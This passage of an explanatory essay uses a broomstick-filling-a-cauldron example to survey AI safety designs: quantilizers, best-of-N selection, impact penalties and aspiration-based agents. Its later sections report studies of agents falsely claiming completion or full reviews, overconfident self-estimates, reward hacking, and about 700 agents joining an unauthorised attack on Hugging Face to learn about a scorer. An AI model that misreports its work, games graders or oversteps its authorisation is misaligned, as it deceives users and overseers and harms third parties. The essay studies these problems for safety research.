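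The derivation also assumed that c(a) is never negative, and Carey shows how important this assumption is. Suppose one apprentice in 100 leaves the buckets to put out a fire, which is worth 100 units that the broomstick's utility function doesn't count. This offsets the apprentices' floods, so their unscored effects average zero. But the apprentice who fights the fire leaves the cauldron low, so with q = 0.1 the broomstick never copies that apprentice. It copies the floods ten times as often as the apprentices cause them, so its unscored effects average −10. If unscored effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

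The limit applies to each choice separately. A broomstick that quantilizes at q = 0.1 before each of twelve trips could make some sequence of twelve actions 10¹² times as likely as an apprentice would. If the harm comes from the whole sequence, a tenfold limit on each trip gives little protection. Choosing the whole morning's plan at once restores the tenfold limit, but there are far more possible plans to compare than single actions.

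Even with a good base distribution, a quantilizer can't safely do much that people can't. If only one apprentice in a million would think of a plan that works, q has to be about one in a million, and the limit on harm rises to a million times the apprentice's level. Carey proposes using quantilizers only where a modest improvement on a human is enough. He adds that people must have put everything important into either the utility function or their own behaviour. In 2019 he thought experiments were still needed to find out whether any realistic and important task met these conditions. Filling a cauldron may well meet them. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, last edited in 2024, still describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something practical to build.

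### Tests with sampled answers

Language models have made quantilizers easy to approximate, because a model's ordinary answers can serve as the base distribution. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers, a separate scoring model rates them, and the system outputs the one with the highest score. The system can output an answer only if it is among the N, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was in the base distribution, which is the quantilizer's limit with q = 1/N.

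An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows what the limit is worth. A model has three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the flawed scoring model rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare third answer, a "hack", gets the top score. The example compares the base distribution with full optimisation, and its numbers also give results for the methods in between:

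| Method | Chance of the hack | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 2% | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Best of 75 | 78% | 0.51 |
| Always the top score | 100% | 0.40 |

Selecting answers by score helps only up to a point, after which more selection makes the results worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that when N is large, best-of-N selection leads to reward hacking, in which answers score well without being good. It studies soft best-of-N, a milder variant that picks one of the N answers at random, with better odds for those with higher scores.

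*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the soft variant on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. With no selection, 43.8% of runs completed the task safely and 10.3% involved a violation. Soft selection among 75 candidates raised safe completion by about 8 or 9 percentage points at the better settings. Very soft selection lost most of that gain because it discarded useful information in the scores. No single setting was best on both measures for every type of scoring error. The paper calls the method a "modest mitigation".

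These experiments do not settle how to choose q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied quantilizing to agents that learn from faulty rewards, but it took the cut-off as given and left open how an agent might adjust it while learning. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) avoids part of the difficulty by using the scores more pessimistically, without retraining the scoring model. It assumes that the errors of real scoring models are less severe than the worst case. This can give better answers than a quantilizer, which guards against the worst case everywhere, but only if the assumption is right.

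### Charging for changes to the world

A quantilizer limits how unusual the broomstick's plan may be. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, try to limit its consequences directly, with a utility function of the form

U = u − μR

Here u is the ordinary goal, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets the penalty for each unit of change. R has no upper limit, but u must have a maximum that is not too hard to approach. If the broomstick earned a point for every full cauldron, it could fill enough of them to outweigh the penalty for any amount of damage.

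To define R, Armstrong and Levinstein compare two possibilities, that the AI came on and that it never did. They suggest sending the start signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failure, so that the second possibility has a nonzero probability. They would then choose millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotational speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter. R is the largest difference that the AI's activation makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. Nobody needs to measure them all, because the AI uses its own best estimates. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI could not take over the world without changing many of these facts at once.

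Unpredictable effects of small actions should not count. If the AI serves apricots to a voter at breakfast and this happens to swing a very close election, the effect is large, but the AI could not have predicted it. The probabilities of the two results therefore hardly change, and neither does R. Armstrong and Levinstein also consider measuring how important it would be, for a wide range of things people might care about, to know that the AI was turned on, or how much evidence a future observer would need to tell that it was.

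For the cauldron, give twelve buckets an R of 0.02 and diverting the stream an R of 0.5, with success probabilities of 0.96 and 0.9999:

| μ | Do nothing | Twelve buckets | Divert the stream | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −1.04 | −49 | Do nothing |
| 10 | 0 | 0.76 | −4 | Buckets |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.958 | 0.950 | Buckets |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.960 | 0.995 | Stream |

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest starting with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI does something useful. That works well with these numbers, because the broomstick carries buckets at any μ between about 0.08 and 48. But they warn that the useful range may be so narrow that the next step down skips it, or that it may not exist. For example, a walking broomstick might attract so much attention that carrying twelve buckets had an R of 0.49. As μ fell, the first plan to beat doing nothing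 would be the stream, at just under 2, and the broomstick would not carry buckets at any setting.

The penalty weight μ now determines when to stop gathering evidence, as the confidence threshold did before. Removing a little more doubt is worthwhile only if the gain in the probability of success exceeds μ times the extra impact, R. If taking a neighbour's camera raised that probability from 0.9995 to 0.9999995 and added 0.01 to R, it would be worthwhile only if μ were below about 0.05. This design limits impact better than it limits effort. The penalty weakens the incentive to acquire resources, but it does little to limit checking that has almost no impact, such as a broomstick watching the cauldron all year.

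It also penalises success, because a full cauldron is a change. If the broomstick had never been switched on, Mickey would have found the cauldron empty, so the broomstick could lower R by making him act as if it were still empty. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a way to avoid this. In their example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, or a stock is picked at random if the AI is never switched on. If the chosen stock outperforms the rest, the owners announce that the advice was good. R then compares worlds with the AI on and off, but only those in which the announcement is made. For the broomstick, the comparison would be with mornings when somebody else filled the cauldron, so R would still penalise a flood but not the filling itself.

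The main objection is that the design depends entirely on R, and a clever enough AI may find a change that R does not register. Armstrong and Levinstein reply that each extra variable makes this harder, since the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once. They are less confident about self-modification. The AI calculates R with its own probability estimates, so it might lower R by altering the part of itself that produces those estimates. An agent committed to low impact would have reason to keep that part accurate, but they say this argument "does not feel fully reassuring". Several low-impact AIs could also have a large combined impact.

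*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids the search for μ by ranking low impact above the task. Its penalty measures how far an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Within its model, the paper proves that any policy that sometimes has more impact than necessary is worse than one that never does. The task matters only once the agent has met that standard, along with others such as sending truthful messages. No gain at the task can justify any avoidable impact, which protects the neighbour's camera completely, but the agent would also give up a large gain for Mickey to avoid a trivial disturbance.

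### Treating too much as a failure

An impact penalty still rewards the broomstick for raising its chance of success until the penalty outweighs the gain. An aspiration-based design instead treats exceeding the target as a failure. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes such an agent, as part of a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The user chooses some quantities and a set of acceptable values for their expected totals, called an aspiration. For example, if the aspiration is to buy ten apples and oranges for at most one euro each, buying nine or eleven pieces of fruit would miss the target.

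Suppose Mickey wants twelve buckets of water and the broomstick has time for two rounds. In the first, it has a 3/4 chance of delivering six buckets and a 1/4 chance of stumbling and delivering two, an average of five. In the second, it can deliver exactly zero, four or eight. It passes the target from one step to the next like this:

1. It works backwards from the deadline to find the lowest and highest totals it can expect. The second round adds between 0 and 8 to the first round's 5, so the range is 5 to 13.
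2. It locates the target in that range. Twelve is seven-eighths of the way from 5 to 13.
3. After the first round, it takes the same position in the range that remains. Seven-eighths of the way from 0 to 8 is 7, so it now aims for seven more buckets.
4. No single load is seven, so it mixes two. It delivers eight buckets with probability 3/4 and four with probability 1/4, which averages seven.

The expected total is 5 + 7 = 12. If the aspiration is a range instead of a single number, the algorithm moves the range into each new set of possibilities and shrinks it if it doesn't fit. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent always fulfils a feasible aspiration if its model of the world is right. The work at each step does not grow with the number of states in the model. With two quantities, such as water and mess, the agent needs three reference policies, whose expected results form a triangle,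 and it can reach any target inside the triangle by mixing the policies. Finding those policies is the only part without a proven time limit. On random test problems, the number of rounds needed to find them seemed to grow only in proportion to the number of quantities.

The range replaces the threshold. If Mickey sets it at a 95% to 97% chance of a full cauldron, the broomstick has no reason to raise 96% to 99.99%, and becoming a maximiser would make it miss the range. With no upper limit, it would start as a satisficer, though the top of its range might drop below the maximum as it worked. An exact target would be riskier than a range because it rewards the kind of precision that led Chivers's reader to imagine a device for wrecking the cauldron.

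But an average can match the target even if no single result does. In the example, the cauldron ends up with 14, 10 or 6 buckets, never 12. The broomstick aims for seven more buckets whether or not it stumbled, because the rule preserves the average rather than making up for bad luck. A range of 95% to 97% would still let the broomstick divert the stream 96% of the time.

Dima and colleagues reply first that the user can set limits on the probabilities of particular events, such as at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron and at most a 1% chance of a flood. Those limits rule out the stream, but only if the user thinks of floods. Second, the agent can prefer acceptable actions that are safer in general. One criterion, "disordering potential", measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, and would count against putting a broomstick in charge of a torrent. Dima and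 colleagues advise against minimising any such measure outright, since that would bring back the problem of maximising. They prefer a random choice weighted towards safer actions.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent can fully observe its situation. The broomstick in the example always knows how many buckets it has delivered, so it never has the doubt that gave Bostrom's AI a reason to recount its paperclips. An agent with a fogged camera could use its own credences to aim for an average within a range, but the actual average could fall outside that range if those credences were poorly calibrated.

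*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies a related kind of goal. Its agents are rewarded for bringing simulated needs, such as hunger, back to a set level, but not for going beyond it. They can also earn a reward by solving a puzzle, and in some versions they can cheat by tampering. An agent that never solves the puzzle can collect at most 0.75, however often it refills its needs or tampers. Every layout had a solution worth more than that, so the best policy was always to solve the puzzle. In 1,749 episodes that ended without a solution, the highest discounted return was −0.535, so stopping short did not earn those agents more than solving the puzzle would have.

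### Subprocesses with no stopping point

A careful rule for choosing plans may not limit every part of the program that carries them out. If renting another computer always slightly improved the result of Arbital's subprocess, which makes memory use as efficient as possible, the subprocess could keep renting computers after the broomstick had stopped carrying water. A plan that included these rentals would still have a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, because they hardly affect the water.

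A quantilizer would not prevent this if it sampled only the broomstick's outward plans, because the memory routine would not be among the things it sampled. The quantilizer's search for the top tenth of plans could also become open-ended if its designers asked for the most accurate ranking possible. An impact penalty works better because R compares the world with the whole AI on to the world with it off, so it includes the rentals. The broomstick would then have reason to restrain the routine, if it foresaw what the routine would do.

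Aspirations can go further, because Dima and colleagues let a high-level planner give each subtask its own acceptable range. The memory routine could be told to free between 2 and 3 gigabytes, and freeing a fourth would then be a mistake. Their planner still does some maximising, however. When there is only one quantity to track, its two reference policies are the ones that maximise and minimise the total. The broomstick therefore has to work out how to bring as much water as it can before it can settle on twelve buckets, and a fault that made it carry out that policy instead of consulting it would flood the workshop.

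## Do current AI agents stop too early or go too far?

Unlike the broomstick, most AI agents now in use have no confidence threshold that anyone wrote down. They run on language models, which developers train on large amounts of text and then on tasks. The model writes text and calls tools, such as a file reader or a command line, and a surrounding program runs each tool and returns the output. This cycle can end in several ways:

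- The model decides that it is done, and writes a final message or calls a function that marks the task as finished.
- An external test passes, and the surrounding program ends the run.
- The agent runs out of budget, such as a limit on steps, time or money.
- An outer loop checks the work whenever the model reports that it is done, and sends it back to work until the check passes.

None of these requires a probability, but a developer who lets an agent stop when a test passes has implicitly set a confidence threshold, and it falls as the task gets harder. Suppose the test passes every correct attempt and one in 20 incorrect ones. If half of the agent's attempts are correct, a pass justifies 95% confidence that the attempt is correct. If only one in ten is correct, a pass justifies 69%. If the task is impossible, an outer loop that keeps requesting attempts until one passes will accept a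 bad one after 20 tries on average.

When the model itself decides that its goal is accomplished, its threshold depends on what it learned in training. We can only find out how well that threshold works by comparing what agents report with what they did.

### False claims of completion

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claimed success after failing in tau2-bench, a test in which they handle customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. An agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the company's database contains no refund. The data covered 9,876 conversations and eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. They claimed success in 616 of these (36%), and in 753 they admitted that they could not finish or handed the customer to someone else. The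 other 361 endings were ambiguous. Advani sorted the closing messages by their wording, and human readers agreed with the labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

The agents succeeded in the remaining 8,146 conversations. If they claimed success in all of those, only 7% of their claims of success were false, even though they claimed success in more than a third of their failures. The same gap between the two error rates appeared in the threshold arithmetic for an agent that usually succeeds. A company that found 93% of its agents' claims to be true could easily overlook how many failures the agents had reported as successes.

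The share of failures that agents falsely reported as successes ranged from 13% for one model family to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering. Its reasoning tended to justify the claim of success instead of checking it. The setting mattered even more, with agents claiming success in 45% of airline failures and 47% of retail failures but only 3% of telecom failures. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani thinks this may explain the difference, but would want more such settings before concluding that it does.

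Advani also studied AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for jobs such as making payments, and finish by recording either "success" or "fail" in a database. Two of the four agent designs always recorded "success" when they finished, so Advani excluded them. The other two recorded a result in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of these (76%) they recorded "success". The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, so this figure may not apply to current models.

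Developers often use a second language model to judge whether an agent has succeeded. When comparing a randomly chosen false success with a randomly chosen real one in tau2-bench, even the best of these judges rated the false one as more suspicious only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simple classifier based on the words in the conversation was right 83% of the time. The judges tended to believe agents that sounded confident, so an outer loop that relies on such a judge may accept a false claim for the same reason a customer would.

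An agent that promises a nonexistent refund might simply have misunderstood what its tools did. This is a less plausible excuse when an agent says it has read a file that it never opened. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested 12 models on five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files for each job would fit in the model's working memory at once. An agent got credit for a file if it saw even one line that appeared only there. In 1,140 runs, agents still missed at least one file 68% of the time. The files also contained planted defects, which show what the user lost:

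| What happened in the run | Share of runs | Share of planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent saw part of every file | 32% | 32% |
| Agent missed files and admitted it | 13% | 77% |
| Agent missed files and did not mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Agent missed files and claimed a full review | 36% | 58% |

When agents missed files, they misled the user 80% of the time, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents missed the most defects in the runs where they admitted the gap, probably in part because many of those runs were reviews of mathematical proofs, where defects were hardest to find. But users in those runs at least knew they could not rely on the review.

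Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed to have reviewed all of it about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. An agent that checked its confidence against a threshold would make that claim much less often after reading so little. These agents do not seem to have based their claims on an estimate of how much they had done.

Smyth and colleagues also told six models to delegate parts of the job to other agents. The models covered more files, but when they still missed some, they misled the user in 83% to 100% of cases.

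Developers know that agents sometimes falsely claim to have finished a task. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic measures such claims in the system cards (reports about new models) for its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. They also cite a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. Because this figure is a share of those episodes rather than of all sessions, it does not measure how often an ordinary user receives a false report.

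The rates in the review experiment are probably higher than in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, and they warn against generalising to all agent tasks. But studies of false success leave out misleading reports about work that succeeded. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that these reports may misdescribe what the agent observed or what its files contain.

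### How well can agents judge their own success?

A false claim of completion does not reveal what credence the agent had, or whether it had anything like one. Researchers can get closer by asking for a probability. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of substantial programming tasks. At several stages, another agent running on the same model estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed:

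| Model | Problems solved | Average estimate a quarter of the way through | Three-quarters of the way through | After reviewing the finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell as the work went on, but by about the same amount whether the attempt went on to succeed or fail. They were high again when an agent reviewed the finished code. In one case, an agent that had seen only the problem gave a 45% chance of success, because it had spotted a technical detail that would be hard to get right. An agent that reviewed the finished solution found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the solution failed.

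These figures make it possible to test a threshold. Suppose a developer accepted every solution that the reviewing agent rated at 70% or more. Across the three models, the reviewers gave at least that rating to 72% of the failed attempts. The models solved 28% of the problems on average, so if the reviewers had been calibrated, the share of failures they accepted could have been at most

(0.28/0.72) × (0.30/0.70) ≈ 0.17

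In other words, they let through more than four times as many failures as the threshold should allow.

A developer who knew about this bias could correct it by lowering every estimate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard correction removed nearly all the calibration error, but it could not make the reviewer better at telling successes from failures. The reviewer had only a 58% chance of rating a random success above a random failure, so most of the corrected estimates would have to be close to 35%, the model's overall success rate. An agent with a threshold of 95%, which it can now reach mainly because it is overconfident, would then hardly ever be able to stop.

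Self-verification works better when the reviewer has to look for faults. Kaddour and colleagues told some reviewers to find bugs before estimating the chance that a change was right. In one case, an ordinary reviewer approved a small change to a library catalogue and gave it an 85% chance. A bug-hunting reviewer gave the same change 25%, having noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information. The change was wrong. Overall, bug-hunting cut the share of failed attempts rated at 70% or more from 72% to 45%, still far above 17%, and raised the cost per review from $0.23 to $0.52.

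For GPT-5.2-Codex, bug-hunting lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by almost the same amount, so it did little to help the reviewer tell them apart. For the other two models, the estimates fell further for bad solutions, but with only 100 problems the difference could be due to chance. None of the reviewers could run the code. An agent that can run good tests has better evidence and might judge its own success much more accurately.

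Asking a different model may not help much either. Before any work had started, the three models' forecasts all agreed for 87% of the problems, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. The models seem to share a fault, similar to a bug in the software that runs all of the broomstick's cameras, so three optimistic forecasts provide little more evidence than one.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate, and suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to. It considers stated confidence better suited to ranking attempts from more to less likely to succeed, which would still help someone decide which ones to check.

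A model's internal activity may be better evidence of its success than what it writes. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) used the internal activity of three small open models to predict whether they would succeed at command-line, database and Python tasks. These predictions were consistently better than ones based on the models' output. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) instead trained a separate program to estimate confidence from the record of an agent's whole run. A developer could apply a threshold to either kind of estimate without trusting the agent's own statement. But rewarding the agent for a high estimate during training would be risky, because it might learn to raise the estimate without doing better work.

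### Agents that keep going

None of these studies measures over-verification. To measure it, researchers would have to decide how much checking each task needed and count any checks beyond that. The closest available figures suggest that agents check too little. In the review experiment, only 19% of runs read every line, and even among the runs that saw part of every file, 18% read less than half of the lines. Smyth and colleagues also cite studies in which agents left some of their tool-call budget unused, or stopped early because they had trained on short tasks. However, none of these figures would detect redundant checking, such as a programming agent running the same passing test forty times.

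There is clearer evidence of agents going too far in another sense, by doing more than they were authorised to do. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models under reduced safeguards. About 700 agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt took part in the outside investigation it summarises. OpenAI described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

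The full report on that investigation came from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers. (The scorer was the program that would mark their work.) METR had an AI model label the reasons that appeared in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

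| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records. These numbers are rough because METR did not have time to check the labels carefully and found these two motives hard to tell apart. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to label the motives, and warned that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records it was reading.

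Many of the agents had been given tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are like this. The agents had found another way to produce the answers that the scorer counted as correct, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they had.

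OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists persistence as a valuable trait that can amplify misalignment. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes on his blog, OpenAI says the agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they put more effort into reasoning. EHO Musings, a personal newsletter, blames the incident more on the test, which had clear criteria for success but no satisfactory way to fail.

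*Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI*, a post published before METR's report, calls the behaviour "score-seeking", meaning trying to get a high score on the current task regardless of instructions or side effects, without any long-term plan. It also stresses how little was known about the models at the time. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal* offers a similar reading, in which the agents acted as if only satisfying the grader mattered. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog considers score-seeking plausible but points out that extreme behaviour in one evaluation does not demonstrate a lasting drive for power.

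These explanations are compatible. The agents may have been aiming for a high score, and they may have kept trying both because they were persistent and because the test gave them no acceptable way to fail. But the explanations suggest different remedies. If the main problem was the test, its designers could reward an agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible.

Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI reduced an earlier model's false claims by giving it impossible tasks during training and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 94% of the reviews they left incomplete. Either the earlier training did not generalize to tasks that were possible but tedious, or later training weakened its effect.

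### Does this support the theoretical argument?

According to the argument about Bostrom's paperclip AI, an agent will keep working because it can never be certain that it has finished. *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, argues that this is unlikely in practice because current models are satisficers and do not seem to reason about minimising uncertainty. In the comments, its author adds that there is no empirical support so far for the idea that a model would become a maximiser to reduce its uncertainty. One commenter replied that models stop mainly because they lack the ability to continue, for example because they handle very long tasks badly. On this view, a more capable model with the same values would behave like a maximiser, so the behaviour of current models is a poor guide to how more capable ones would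 behave.

The studies of false completion support the author's observation that agents stop, but not the claim that they are satisficers. Simon's satisficer stops when an option meets a set standard. The agents in the review experiment claimed to have finished after reading anything from a small fraction of the material to nearly all of it, so it is hard to see what standard they were applying. These results do not refute the theoretical argument either, because it concerns agents that maximise expected utility. They show that these agents do not fully fit that description, at least if their goal was the one the user gave them.

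The agents may have had a different goal. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of completion, because graders often cannot tell finished work from a convincing report of it. An agent trained this way would have something like a credence goal, but it would try to raise the grader's credence that the task is done, not its own. Claiming to have read the files is the easiest way to do that if nobody will check. An agent that expects a check has to do the work, admit failure or find a way to influence the check.

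This would explain why false claims were rare when a customer could verify the result, and why agents with impossible tasks focused so much on the scorer. It would also mean that adding a check can turn an agent that stops too early into one that goes too far, if the agent is capable enough and the task is too hard. But the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Smyth and colleagues did not test it, and they offer an alternative. If the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did the work they reported, the agents would never have learned the difference between finishing a task and saying that they had. METR did not investigate how the July behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

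The July incident resembles Bostrom's example in one respect. The agents wanted information because it could change what they did next, which in theory is when information has value to a maximiser. But they expected the scorer to reject the answers they had, so they weren't trying to remove a last trace of doubt. They were closer to the broomstick with an unreachable threshold, which looks for other people's cameras because nothing it already has is enough. A true case of endless recounting would involve agents that already expected to pass and kept breaking rules to become slightly surer.

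Even this comparison assumes that the agents were weighing consequences. Nobody programmed them to calculate expected utility, and training could instead have given them a habit of persistence, because persistent attempts solved more of the hard problems they trained on. Either a habit or a calculation could have led to what happened in July.

An experiment could test whether agents keep checking because they weigh the consequences or because they persist out of habit. Researchers could give agents a task they had almost certainly completed, tell them exactly how the scorer worked, and vary how much effort another check would take and whether its result could change anything. An agent that weighed the consequences would check more when checking was easy and useful and stop when it was neither, whereas an agent that persisted out of habit would check about as much each time. The experiment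 would also directly measure over-verification.
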